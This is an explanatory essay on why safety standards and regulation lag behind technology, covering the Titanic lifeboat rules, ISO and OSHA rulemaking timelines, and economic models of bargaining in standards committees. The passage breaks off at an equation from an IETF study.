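# Why safety infrastructure lags behind the capabilities it is meant to constrain

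## How a safety rule reaches the equipment it governs

Safety infrastructure consists of the standards, certification bodies, tests and built-in safeguards that people use to keep a technology within safe limits. It tends to lag behind the technology because committees write rules for the equipment they know, legislators and inspectors take time to put those rules into force, and owners keep running equipment they bought under earlier rules. The safeguards in force therefore often suit the machines of several years earlier. Lawyers have made this complaint about railways, computers and in vitro fertilisation, and it has become stronger with artificial intelligence (AI), where the capabilities of the leading models change within months.

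### The lifeboat scale of 1894

When the British liner *Titanic* sank in April 1912, British rules set the number of lifeboats on a passenger ship from a table that the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of merchant shipping, had issued in March 1894. The table went by gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), and its top category covered ships of "10,000 and upwards". The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry (1912) set out the requirements in *Board of Trade's Administration*. Any ship above 10,000 tons needed 16 boats under davits, the small cranes that lower them, with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. An emigrant ship whose boats could not hold everyone had to add three-quarters more capacity in boats or rafts, for a total of 9,625 cubic feet, or room for 962 people. The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons and had boats for 1,178 people, which exceeded the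 requirement by about a fifth but was enough for just over half of the 2,201 people aboard.

The ship also had the required paperwork. Its *Passenger Certificate*, which the Board issued on 4 April 1912, declared it fit to carry 3,547 passengers and crew and listed boats with room for 1,167.

The Board knew of the hazard by 1886, when a committee of its own officers pointed out that the law required a ship with 1,200 people aboard to carry boats for only 216 of them. Although the committee noted that the Atlantic emigrant trade had lately lost remarkably few lives, it recommended life-saving gear for everyone. A House of Commons committee reached much the same view a year later. The Board then produced a scale that ended at 9,000 tons, and added one more line in 1894. In the *Testimony of Sir Walter J. Howell*, the Board's assistant secretary agreed that the largest ship afloat when that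 line took effect, the *Lucania*, already measured 12,952 tons. The line remained unchanged for 18 years. Cumbersome procedure does not explain the delay, since an amendment only had to lie before Parliament for 40 days, and the Board amended other parts of the rules in 1909, 1910 and 1911.

Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, gave the inquiry his reasons for leaving the scale alone. He said that the Atlantic trade had an excellent safety record. Newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments, the companies had agreed on routes that avoided ice and fog, and ships now had wireless telegraphy. More boats would clutter the decks and need extra crew who would have no other work. Owners were also already carrying more boats than the scale required. Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in these reasons but found that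 they did not justify the delay. He concluded instead that owners carried extra boats because they could see that the scale was too low.

### The chain of delays

Between a known hazard and safer equipment lie five links, each with its own delay.

Recognition is the time from the first good evidence of a hazard to a decision to write or revise a rule. Investigators, researchers and insurers supply the evidence, and a regulator or a standards body makes the decision.

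Drafting comes next. A standard is a published technical document, usually agreed by a committee, that specifies how something should be built, tested or managed. Today, standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) run most of these committees. The Board of Trade wrote its own rules but consulted an advisory committee from the shipping trade. According to Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament, 28 members signed the committee's report on lifeboats after the disaster: nine for the shipowners, nine for the officers, pilots and crews, six for the underwriters, and four for the shipbuilders and naval architects.

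A safety standard usually gains legal force when a parliament or ministry cites it in a law or regulation. A large buyer can do something similar by writing the standard into its contracts.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a particular product, version or organisation meets a standard. For British liners, a surveyor inspected the ship and signed a declaration, and the Board of Trade then issued the certificate. One surveyor told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that he had "finished with her" after making his declaration.

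The last step in putting a new safety rule into effect is to replace or alter the equipment, software and skills already in use, which engineers call the installed base, unless the rule exempts them. Owners do this work and mostly pay for it.

The revision of the lifeboat scale shows how unequal the links can be.

| Link | The lifeboat scale | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | From the first liner of 20,000 tons (1901) to the Board's decision to seek a revision (February 1911) | About ten years |
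| Drafting | From that decision to the final rules of 17 January 1913 | 23 months |
| Legal reference | The rules lay before Parliament until 2 March 1913 | 40 days |
| Certification | Passenger certificates ran for about a year | Up to a year |
| Replacement | Owners could not get the new appliances delivered in time | Unfinished when the rules took effect |

Little of the time spent on the new lifeboat rule went into drafting it. Within a fortnight of the Board's request in February 1911, its surveyors had sent in new scales. The strictest would have given the *Titanic* boats for everyone aboard, unless the owners claimed a reduction for watertight compartments. The advisory committee reported in July, and its proposal, which the inquiry printed in the *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, was much weaker. A ship with approved compartments and wireless could have sailed with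 boats for 830 people, fewer than the *Titanic* actually carried, so adopting the proposal quickly would not have added any boats. The Board then spent months on experiments to decide how deep a lifeboat should be. Its reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, although Mersey was satisfied that officials had begun preparing it earlier.

If each link waits for the one before, the total lag is a plain sum:

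total lag = recognition + drafting + legal reference + certification + replacement

When two links overlap, the total time falls by the length of the overlap. Howell told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that after the sinking the President of the Board held conferences with shipowners to see what they could do before any new rule was ready. Delays can also continue after the law has changed. In Hansard (1913), Lord Inverclyde complained that owners could not order the appliances until the Board published the final rules, and that the Board had temporarily accepted life-belts and life-buoys instead.

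The faster a technology changes, the further a safety rule falls behind during a given delay. The largest liner grew from 12,952 tons in 1894 to 46,328 in 1912, doubling roughly every ten years. At that rate, it would grow about 15 per cent during a two-year delay. If the relevant quantity doubled every year instead, it would quadruple in the same two years.

Not every document has to go through every step. A voluntary standard can reach equipment without waiting for a legislature, but it binds nobody until a firm adopts it or a customer insists on it. Referring to a standard in law gives it more force but adds another delay. If the law names a dated edition, a newer edition has no legal effect until somebody amends the reference. European law, including the AI Act, often uses a softer form of reference. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's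 request and cited in the EU's Official Journal), its product is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A regulator can also write the technical rule itself, as the Board of Trade did. That removes the handover between committee and government, but the regulator's staff must then keep the details current.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for the general difficulty that the speed of technology "outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). A US appeals court noted the same difficulty in the 2001 antitrust case against Microsoft, remarking that the conduct at issue was six years old, which seemed an eternity in the computer industry.

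Safety rules may lag partly because governments have slowed down. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes what American lawyers call ossification. Over the decades, Congress, the courts and the White House have added so many analyses and reviews to federal rulemaking that agencies draft rules anticipating lawsuits, or avoid making them at all. Scholars still disagree about how far this has gone and why.

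In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates his dilemma. People know too little about a young technology's effects to say which controls would be desirable, and by the time they know enough, firms and users with an interest in the technology obstruct control. Collingridge's example was the car. Its design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see the pollution, change had become slow and expensive.

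The two ideas often appear together, but they have conflicting implications for how quickly to act. Shortening every link would be the remedy if slowness were the whole problem, but on Collingridge's account a committee that starts earlier also knows less.

Only the later half of his dilemma applies to the lifeboats, because the Board could not claim ignorance after 1886. In its letter of 16 April 1912, the Board observed that builders could easily fit more davits if they knew the requirement before they drew up the plans, and asked whether new rules should apply to ships already built, given the "heavy expense" of structural alterations. That October, the shipowners' spokesman told the Commons that some existing ships would need so much ballast to carry the extra boats that they would run at a loss.

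### Is the law in a race?

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that a race is a good picture of law and technology, because it treats them as two things at measurable stages of progress (*Recurring Dilemmas*, 2007). Most inventions need no new law. She illustrates this with Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he found no law of churns. Her earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, makes the same point with murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. On her analysis, what people call lag is one of four separate problems: a new activity may need a special rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for the rule may have disappeared.

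Dickinson accepts that rulemaking is slow and concludes that legislators should mostly stop trying to keep up with technology, because the general law of negligence, contract and fraud already covers new machines, including AI.

This is too optimistic for safety equipment, as one of Bennett Moses's own examples shows. American courts in the nineteenth century held that railway workers assumed the risks of their job, reasoning that the workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Inventors then developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install. The general rule still shielded the companies from liability, so they had little reason to buy the equipment. Of the 94,787 freight cars new in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893, Congress passed a special statute requiring the equipment.

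Broadly worded rules also have limits. Bennett Moses compares a rule requiring cars to have anti-lock brakes with one requiring them to stop within a set distance on a wet road. The stopping-distance rule allows for better brakes, but it would still unfairly exclude a future car that protected people by bouncing harmlessly off whatever it hit. A rule that everyone must act so as to preserve human life would cover every conceivable vehicle, but it would hardly affect how carmakers design them. Engineers need a definite standard to build to, but more definite standards are likely to become outdated sooner.

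### When an old rule does harm

A rule's age is therefore a poor test of whether it is still adequate. The 1894 lifeboat scale was 18 years old in 1912, yet by the advisory committee's figures the existing rules still provided places for everyone on 90 per cent of British foreign-going passenger and emigrant ships, so the lag was harmless for those ships.

A lag becomes harmful when the equipment has outgrown the assumptions behind the rule and nothing else covers the resulting danger. Chalmers defended the lifeboat rule by arguing that better hulls, safer routes, wireless and the owners' own prudence covered it. His argument was reasonable, and it rested on a run of years without a disaster. But regulators could have written a better rule at the time, and waiting taught them little that was worth the risk, since the surveyors needed only days to draft larger lifeboat scales.

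Still, the old table does not explain all the deaths, because the boats had 1,178 places and only about 700 people survived. Mersey's *Recommendations* therefore called for regular drills and trained boat crews as well as places for all. They also proposed basing the number of places on the number of people carried instead of the ship's tonnage. This removed the assumption that had failed, because a requirement of one place per person grows with the ship.

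Outdated rules can also be too strict. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Research soon showed that at high doses perhaps half of all chemicals would fail such a test. The courts would not let regulators exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

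## How standards are written and revised, and how long it takes

The Board of Trade took 23 months to draft its new lifeboat scale. An ISO committee now has up to 36 months to bring a draft to its final vote, under rules that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) put into force on 5 October 2026. The delay continues after publication, because a standard becomes more outdated until the committee replaces it, and a law that cites the old edition can keep it in force for decades after that.

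### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. A committee's participating members are those that agree to work on its subject and vote on its drafts. ISO/IEC (2026) set the same sequence of stages for every international standard.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | A committee explores a subject that is not yet ready for a project | Up to 24 months |
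| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write a text | No separate limit |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final draft | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

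An ISO or IEC project can start only if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, supply experts. The committee must respond to every comment on its draft and may circulate several versions before the chair judges that it has reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Members who keep objecting have a right to be heard, but they cannot veto the draft.

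The enquiry draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The committee can still make technical changes in response to the comments. But in the final ballot, national bodies can only accept or reject the text, and the central office files their comments for the next revision. If the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry, it skips the final ballot.

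Much of the time is spent waiting. The default voting and comment periods total 38 weeks, and committee secretariats and the central office may take up to 50 more to prepare, distribute and publish the texts. After an enquiry draft goes out, the allowed times add up to 52 weeks: 12 for the vote, 16 for the final text, 12 to distribute it, six for the final vote and six to publish.

The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. The 36 months exclude the proposal vote and the last two stages, which bring the total to about 44 months for a project that uses all its time. With two years of preliminary work and the extension, the total is about 80 months, or nearly seven years. Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count.

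ISO's management board cut the limit from seven years to five, according to an old notice from the board, and slides from Japan's standards organisations, JISC/JSA (2026), show that the new rules replace five years with 36 months. Committees also used to choose between development tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, which ISO (2026) abolished. In ISO's planning chart for those tracks, the last 13 months of the 24-month and 36-month versions were the same, so the slower one only gave committees an extra year for drafting.

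Committees did not always keep to the development track they first chose. In November 2023, ISO/TC 154 registered a revision of ISO 7372, a directory of data elements for trade documents, with a 24-month target. By February 2024 the project leader thought this too short, and the committee moved to 36 months, with publication due in November 2026 (*change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)*, 2024).

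Firmer deadlines may also affect the nature of the standards as well as the planning. A long-time member of the joint committee on information security makes this prediction in *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a blog post that its writer admits is somewhat jaundiced. A committee in a hurry can instead issue a Publicly Available Specification, a lesser document that needs only one eight-week ballot and a simple majority. It lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into something more permanent.

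### Reviews and revisions

ISO has long reviewed each standard at least every five years. In each review, the committee in charge decides whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard, and it often makes no change. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*, the committee for ISO 9001, the widely used quality management standard, reviewed the 2015 edition and concluded that it was still useful as it stood. A decision to revise starts a new project with its own 36-month limit, so a committee that waits for the five-year review and then uses the full 36 months will leave at least eight years between editions.

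This schedule will soon become more relaxed. From 1 May 2027, ISO will replace the five-year review with "stability dates", until which users can expect a document to stay the same. The date for a first edition can be at most five years away, but each time the committee confirms the standard, it can set a new date up to 12 years ahead, with no limit on the number of confirmations. A committee could therefore confirm a standard in its fifth year and not have to review it again until its seventeenth. It may start a revision earlier if it sees a need, so the change will matter most for standards that nobody is pressing to revise.

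CEN, the European standards body, says in its *Review of European Standards* that it does not review the standards it shares with ISO. When ISO confirms one, CEN treats the European version as confirmed too.

Some American codes follow a fixed calendar instead. The National Fire Protection Association publishes its Fire Code every three years, with recent editions dated 2018, 2021 and 2024. Nobody has to persuade a committee to open the document, and a proposal that misses one edition can go into the next. The schedule also creates steady work for committee members and for the builders and inspectors who must learn each edition. States and cities adopt particular editions by law, often some years after publication, so not every town gets a new code every three years.

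### The age of a rule in force

How old is the technical content of a rule on a typical day? Suppose that the content freezes *d* years before the rule takes effect, and that a new edition takes effect every *T* years. On the day the rule takes effect, its content is already *d* years old. After a further *t* years it is *d* + *t* years old, and just before the next edition replaces it the age reaches *d* + *T*. Since the age rises steadily between these two values, the average is halfway between them:

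average age = *d* + *T*/2

For example, take *d* = 1 and *T* = 5. The standard's content is then between one and six years old, and 3.5 years old on average. A capability that doubles every six months doubles seven times in 3.5 years, a 128-fold increase. By the time the content is six years old, just before the new edition arrives, the capability has doubled 12 times, a 4,096-fold increase. The average gap over the five-year cycle is about 590-fold, well above 128-fold, because most of the growth happens late in the cycle. These numbers follow from the assumptions and do not measure any real technology.

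Assuming a delay *d* of one year is reasonable for ISO, since 52 weeks can pass between an enquiry draft and publication, but one year is too short if a law then gives firms time to comply. Five years is a short interval for *T*. If the interval is eight years, the average age rises to five years.

Under the formula, cutting a year from the time between freezing a standard's content and putting it into effect makes that content a year younger on average, while cutting a year from the interval between revisions makes it only six months younger.

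In practice, the time between revisions varies widely by industry. ISO 45001, the standard for managing workplace safety, dates from 2018, and BSI, the British standards body, gives January 2027 as the target date for the standard's successor. Standards for industrial robots and aircraft software have gone longer between revisions.

| Standard | Editions | Interval | Average age of content if *d* = 1 |
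|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Code (United States) | 2021 and 2024 | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| ISO 45001, workplace safety management | 2018 and 2027 (target) | about 9 years | about 5.5 years |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2011 and 2025 | 14 years | 8 years |
| DO-178, aircraft software | 1992 (DO-178B) and 2011 (DO-178C) | 19 years | 10.5 years |

A long interval between revisions does less harm when a standard describes a way of working than when it specifies a number or a design. Committees can also add guidance between editions, but the table gives only the age of the main text.

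### How long American workplace rules take

The most thorough count of how long a government agency has actually taken to issue standards comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant safety and health rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO measured the time from OSHA's first announcement of work on a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to publication of the final rule. If OSHA made no such announcement, GAO counted from the rule's first appearance on the agency's published agenda.

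The OSHA rules took from 15 months to 19 years to finish, with an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months). On average, 54 of those months passed before OSHA published a proposal. OSHA took longest on the rule for construction scaffolds, which it began in 1977 and finished in 1996.

| Decade | Rules finished | Average time from start to final rule | Of which after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
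| 1980s | 24 | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months | 50 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months | 36 months |

(One further rule, on cranes, appeared in 2010.)

These figures probably understate the delay, because they leave out every rule that OSHA had abandoned or not yet finished. In 2012 the agency was still working on rules for silica dust, begun in 1997, beryllium, begun in 2000, and walking surfaces, begun in 2003. It issued the silica and walking-surface rules in 2016 and the beryllium rule in January 2017, after 13 to 19 years of work. The figures also exclude the time between the first evidence of a hazard and the start of work on a rule, and the time employers had to comply.

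GAO's auditors interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, who gave three main reasons for the delay. The first was the procedural ossification that Dickinson describes. Since 1980, the required analyses have grown to cover costs, paperwork and effects on small firms. Officials estimated that consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Getting approval for a survey takes at least a year. Court rulings also require OSHA to show that employers in each industry have the technology to meet a rule and can afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, usually only with the employer's permission.

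Changing priorities also delayed rules. The assistant secretaries who run OSHA typically serve about three years, and their successors tend to bring new plans. In the late 1990s, the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to an ergonomics rule, compared with five for a typical rule, and other rules had to wait. OSHA finished the ergonomics rule a year after proposing it, but Congress then annulled it.

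The third reason was court review. Judges uphold most federal agencies' rules unless the rules are "arbitrary" or "capricious", but OSHA must support its rules with "substantial evidence in the record considered as a whole". In 1980, the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene because the agency had not first found that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Officials told GAO that the decision led staff to spend inordinate effort gathering data.

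The timings fit the first of these explanations only loosely. Procedural requirements kept accumulating through the 1990s, yet the average time to finish a rule fell in the following decade, and GAO found no clear trend. But OSHA finished fewer than half as many rules in the 2000s as in the 1990s. The added requirements may have discouraged the agency from starting or finishing rules, and an average of completed rules would not show that effect.

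Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. For nine of the 58 rules, a statute or a court set a timetable, and those rules took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. But Congress and the courts did not choose those nine at random, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. When Congress gave OSHA six months to revise its rule on needle injuries, for example, the agency had already done some of the work, and Congress also exempted it from the usual procedures. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a sister agency, warned that a deadline for one rule can lead an agency to set other problems aside.

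OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency standard that takes effect at once, but it must show that workers face "grave danger" and must replace the emergency standard with a permanent one within six months. It used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or overturned five of the nine at least in part. The last was a lower limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months of the tighter limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain and noted that a permanent rule was expected within a year. OSHA did not use the power again in the period GAO studied. After a September 2011 petition for an emergency standard on extreme heat, the agency relied mainly on education, and it proposed a permanent rule only in August 2024.

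GAO also compared OSHA with two other regulators. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards for sources of 187 listed pollutants and review them at least every eight years. OSHA has no such timetable. Congress chose the pollutants, so the EPA does not have to prove that each one is dangerous before setting standards. The mine agency regulates a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces the more lenient test in court. It had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody had challenged any of them.

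GAO concluded that the three agencies' laws and resources differed too much for either of the other two to serve as a model for OSHA. Its comparison relied on interviews and gave no comparable figures for how many months each agency took, so it cannot show how much time any one difference saves. The mine agency's record still suggests that emergency powers are easier to use when inspectors already know the industry and the legal test is less demanding. GAO's only formal recommendation was that OSHA cooperate more closely with the federal institute that researches workplace hazards. GAO later recorded that the two signed a general agreement in April 2014.

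### Laws that cite a dated edition

American federal agencies must cite standards by date, because government rules limit each reference to the edition that officials approved. An automatic reference to the latest edition would let a private committee change the law without public notice. But the restriction also means that the interval to use in the formula is the time between amendments to the law, however often the committee revises its standard.

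OSHA has had this problem since it was created. The 1970 act that established the agency required it to adopt existing federal and industry standards within two years, without the usual hearings, so that workers would quickly have some protection. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements still refer to or derive from about 200 industry standards. The act did not require the agency to keep them current, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them.

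OSHA's permissible exposure limits, which cap the amount of a substance in workplace air, show how long the delay can last. OSHA took most of them from earlier rules for government contractors. The limits in those rules came from a list that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, published in 1968. The Conference issues a revised list every year, while OSHA has replaced some limits one at a time. Limits from the 1968 list that OSHA has not replaced are 58 years old in 2026.

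In January 1989, OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule that set or updated limits for more than 400 substances and lowered 212 existing ones. The rule took only 15 months, the fastest in GAO's count. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the existing limit left a significant risk and that the new one reduced it as far as was feasible. Labor Department officials told GAO that the ruling had discouraged them from combining many standards in one rule again. Regulating one substance at a time is far slower. The rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, took ten years, and the rule on butadiene, used to make synthetic rubber, took almost 13.

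The court had a point, since showing that a limit is right for one chemical doesn't show what the limit should be for another. But its ruling put the whole burden of proof on those who wanted to change the limits. The old limits had become law in a batch, without hearings, and they remained in force because nobody could replace them the same way.

An employer that follows the current industry standard may be breaking an OSHA rule that cites an earlier version. GAO reported that some employers may put off new equipment or processes to avoid a citation. Inspectors also spend time on requirements that the industry has already replaced. Since 2004 OSHA has been updating some outdated references through a shorter procedure for changes that it expects nobody to oppose. It began with protective equipment, where it thought employers would welcome a rule that matched the industry standard.

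## Why bargaining delays agreement in standards committees

In 1991, the IEC reported that its standards took an average of 87 months to develop. Three years later it had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 per cent, but the earlier stages, when experts draft the text and argue over it, took about as long as before. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) suggest in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that this is because much of a committee's work is bargaining, and a faster office or more frequent meetings will not make members who disagree settle sooner.

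The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules for moving data across the internet, also spends most of its time on the early stages. In 2021 the RFC Editor, the IETF's publishing office, released an analysis of documents from 2018. The average document took three years and four months, of which two years and ten months passed in the working group, before wider review began. Some of that time went into engineering rather than bargaining.

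Most of the research concerns compatibility standards, which let products from different makers work together. Firms usually want some standard, because customers hesitate to buy equipment that may not connect to anything else. But each firm prefers its own technology, because it has a product nearly ready, existing customers to keep or patents to license. In many other negotiations, the side that gains most can pay the others to agree. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they fear antitrust cases and partly because firms might submit weak proposals just so that rivals would pay them to withdraw.

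### Holding out until the other side gives in

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared a committee with a market in which firms commit to a technology and hope that others follow. They modelled the committee as a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out, though delay hurts them, until one gives in. The committee was slower than the market but more likely to end with a single standard, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. It did better still if firms could also commit unilaterally during the talks.

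Holding out is still wasteful. Suppose agreement is worth 2 to the firm whose technology wins and 1 to the loser, and the two firms are evenly matched. In equilibrium, holding out is worth exactly 1 on average, because if it were worth more, neither firm would ever give in, and if it were worth less, both would give in at once. The losses from delay therefore cancel the winner's whole advantage on average. Tossing a coin on the first day would give each firm an average of 1.5.

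A coin toss may pick the worse technology, however. Farrell and Saloner's firms know everything about each other's proposals, so waiting teaches them nothing. Farrell and Simcoe changed that assumption. In their model, two firms each sponsor a proposal whose quality only the sponsor knows. When one gives in, the winner receives *W* times the quality of the winning proposal and the loser receives *L* times that quality. They measure vested interest by how much better it is to win:

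*v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*

A sponsor whose proposal has quality *q* gives in when waiting a moment longer costs as much as it is likely to bring:

*r* × *L* × *G* = *h* × (*W* − *L*) × *q*

The left-hand side is the sponsor's loss from delay. *G* is the average quality of the rival proposals still in the contest, so *L* × *G* is what the sponsor expects from giving in, and *r* is the rate at which that value shrinks with time. The right-hand side is the rate *h* at which the rival is likely to give in, multiplied by the gain from winning. Winning is worth more to a firm with a better proposal, so that firm waits longer and the better proposal always wins.

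The drawback is delay, which grows in proportion to *v*. If the firms become twice as impatient, they give in after half the time, but each month of delay hurts them twice as much, so they are no better off.

### When a neutral tie-breaker helps

Farrell and Simcoe then added a neutral member who cannot judge the proposals but can end the dispute by picking one at random. This member does best to wait at first, while the weakest proposals drop out quickly, and to step in once the harm from further delay outweighs the value of what it would reveal. This happens when the average quality of the remaining proposals has fallen to (1 + *v*) times the quality of the weakest one left.

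For example, suppose that quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the winner gets twice what the loser gets (*v* = 1), the tie-breaker should step in when all proposals with quality below one-third have dropped out. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, this takes about 14 months. If the winner gets four times as much (*v* = 3), the tie-breaker should step in after about seven months, when only proposals below one-seventh have dropped out. The table gives the average quality of the chosen standard, discounted for delay.

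| Winner's payoff relative to loser's | Coin toss at once | Hold out to the end | Neutral tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Four times | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

When participants have a moderate vested interest, holding out works better than an immediate coin toss because it finds the better proposal with a tolerable delay. When their vested interest is strong, holding out is worse than a coin toss, and the tie-breaker improves on both.

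A firm that knows its proposal is poor still gives in early instead of waiting for the coin toss, provided that it expects the tie-breaker to act at the right moment and not before. By then only good rival proposals are left, and the firm earns more by adopting one of them than by winning with its own.

The result assumes that firms hold out longer only because their proposals are better. Farrell and Simcoe point out that small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, in which case holding out reflects a firm's size as well as the quality of its proposal. Choosing at random could also attract bad proposals if firms knew the rule in advance. A government can act as the neutral party. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, cites the US Federal Communications Commission, which chose a standard for digital television after years of delay. Without anyone to break the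 tie, a committee may produce no standard. One group working on ultra-wideband, a short-range wireless technology, disbanded after three years because rival camps could not compromise.

### Bargaining while the technology improves

Members of standards committees improve drafts and trade concessions as they negotiate. War-of-attrition models leave this out and assume that proposals stay fixed while firms wait. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models both activities and separates useful delay from waste.

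At each meeting, every member spends resources to take part and may come up with a better design. The member with the best design so far proposes it and may add a concession, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. If all the others accept, the committee has a standard. Otherwise it meets again.

With two firms, and payoffs that rise one for one with quality, four quantities decide the outcome:

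- *x* is the quality of the proposal, which benefits both firms.
- *ω* (omega) is the private gain to the firm whose design wins.
- *b* is what a concession costs the proposer. The other firm receives only *γb*, where *γ* (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A low *γ* means that concessions are an expensive way to win support.
- *βV* is what each firm expects from refusing and meeting again. *V* is the value of the next meeting, and *β* marks it down for the wait.

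The other firm accepts if *x* + *γb* ≥ *βV*. The proposer is willing to make the offer if *x* + *ω* − *b* ≥ *βV*. Combining the two conditions gives the lowest quality on which the firms can agree:

*q\** = *βV* − *γω*/(1 + *γ*)

The firms settle when the proposal, together with any concessions the winner can make, is as good as what they expect from carrying on.

A larger private gain affects this threshold in two ways. It makes carrying on more attractive, since each firm has an even chance of winning the gain later, worth half of *ω*. It also gives the winner more to offer the loser. If concessions pass on their full value (*γ* = 1), the last term in the formula is also half of *ω*, so the two effects cancel and the threshold does not move. If some of the value is lost in the transfer, the winner cannot fully compensate the loser, and a larger gain raises the threshold.

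Simcoe proves that the committee waits longer than its members' joint interest justifies if and only if members both gain privately from winning and lose by making concessions. When either condition is missing, some delay remains, but it is efficient because the members keep looking for a better design only while the likely improvement is worth another meeting.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that each meeting costs each firm 2, that the best design on offer is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100, and that the firms do not otherwise mind waiting (*β* = 1).

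| Private gain from winning | Share of a concession that reaches the loser | Lowest quality accepted | Average number of meetings | Average net payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 30 | All | 80 | 5 | 95 |
| 30 | Half | 83 | 6 | 93 |
| 30 | None | 90 | 10 | 90 |

Without conflict, the firms accept anything above 80. At 80, another meeting has a one-in-five chance of producing something better, by 10 on average, so its expected gain is 2, which equals its cost.

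Now suppose the winner gains 30 and concessions are useless. A firm facing a rival's proposal of quality 85 would do better to refuse. If it holds out for at least 90, it can expect ten more meetings at a total cost of 20, a standard of quality 95 and an even chance of gaining 30. Its expected payoff is 95 + 15 − 20 = 90, which is more than 85. Its rival would reason the same way in its place, so the committee takes ten meetings instead of five. The five extra meetings cost the two firms 20 in total and improve the standard by only 5 for each, a joint loss of 10.

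The slower committee produces the better standard in this example, with an average quality of 95 instead of 90. Simcoe warns against relying on this, because the extra delay may bring little or no improvement if concessions take the form of clumsy design compromises.

In his model, members hold out only for the part of the gain that goes to the winner. If a standard would benefit everyone more, everyone also loses more from delay and has a reason to hurry, so higher stakes do not always slow a committee down. A large committee may even waste less time than a small one because each member has a smaller chance of winning, though in practice the members often form a few large camps.

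### The test on internet standards

Simcoe tested these ideas on the IETF's work from 1993 to 2003. Academics and government researchers dominated the IETF in its early years. As the internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, brought competing proposals to a committee on instant messaging.

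IETF working groups submitted 3,521 drafts in these years. Simcoe studied 2,601 that their authors had revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became non-binding documents, 933 expired and 62 were still unresolved when he stopped tracking them. The standards took 774 days on average from first draft to last, and the non-binding documents took 595.

Simcoe used the non-binding documents as his control group. They give information or describe experiments, and they go through the same publication process as the standards, often in the same working group. But the IETF does not endorse them, so a firm has little to gain by blocking one. The 179-day gap in the averages could exist simply because standards are harder to write, so to test whether conflict causes delay, Simcoe checked whether the gap was wider in working groups with more commercial participants.

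This approach is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changes in an affected group with how much it changes in an unaffected one. For each working group, Simcoe measured the percentage of organisations on its mailing list with commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. In simplified form, his equation is:

days = *α* × standard + *β* × share + *τ* × (standard × share) + other factors

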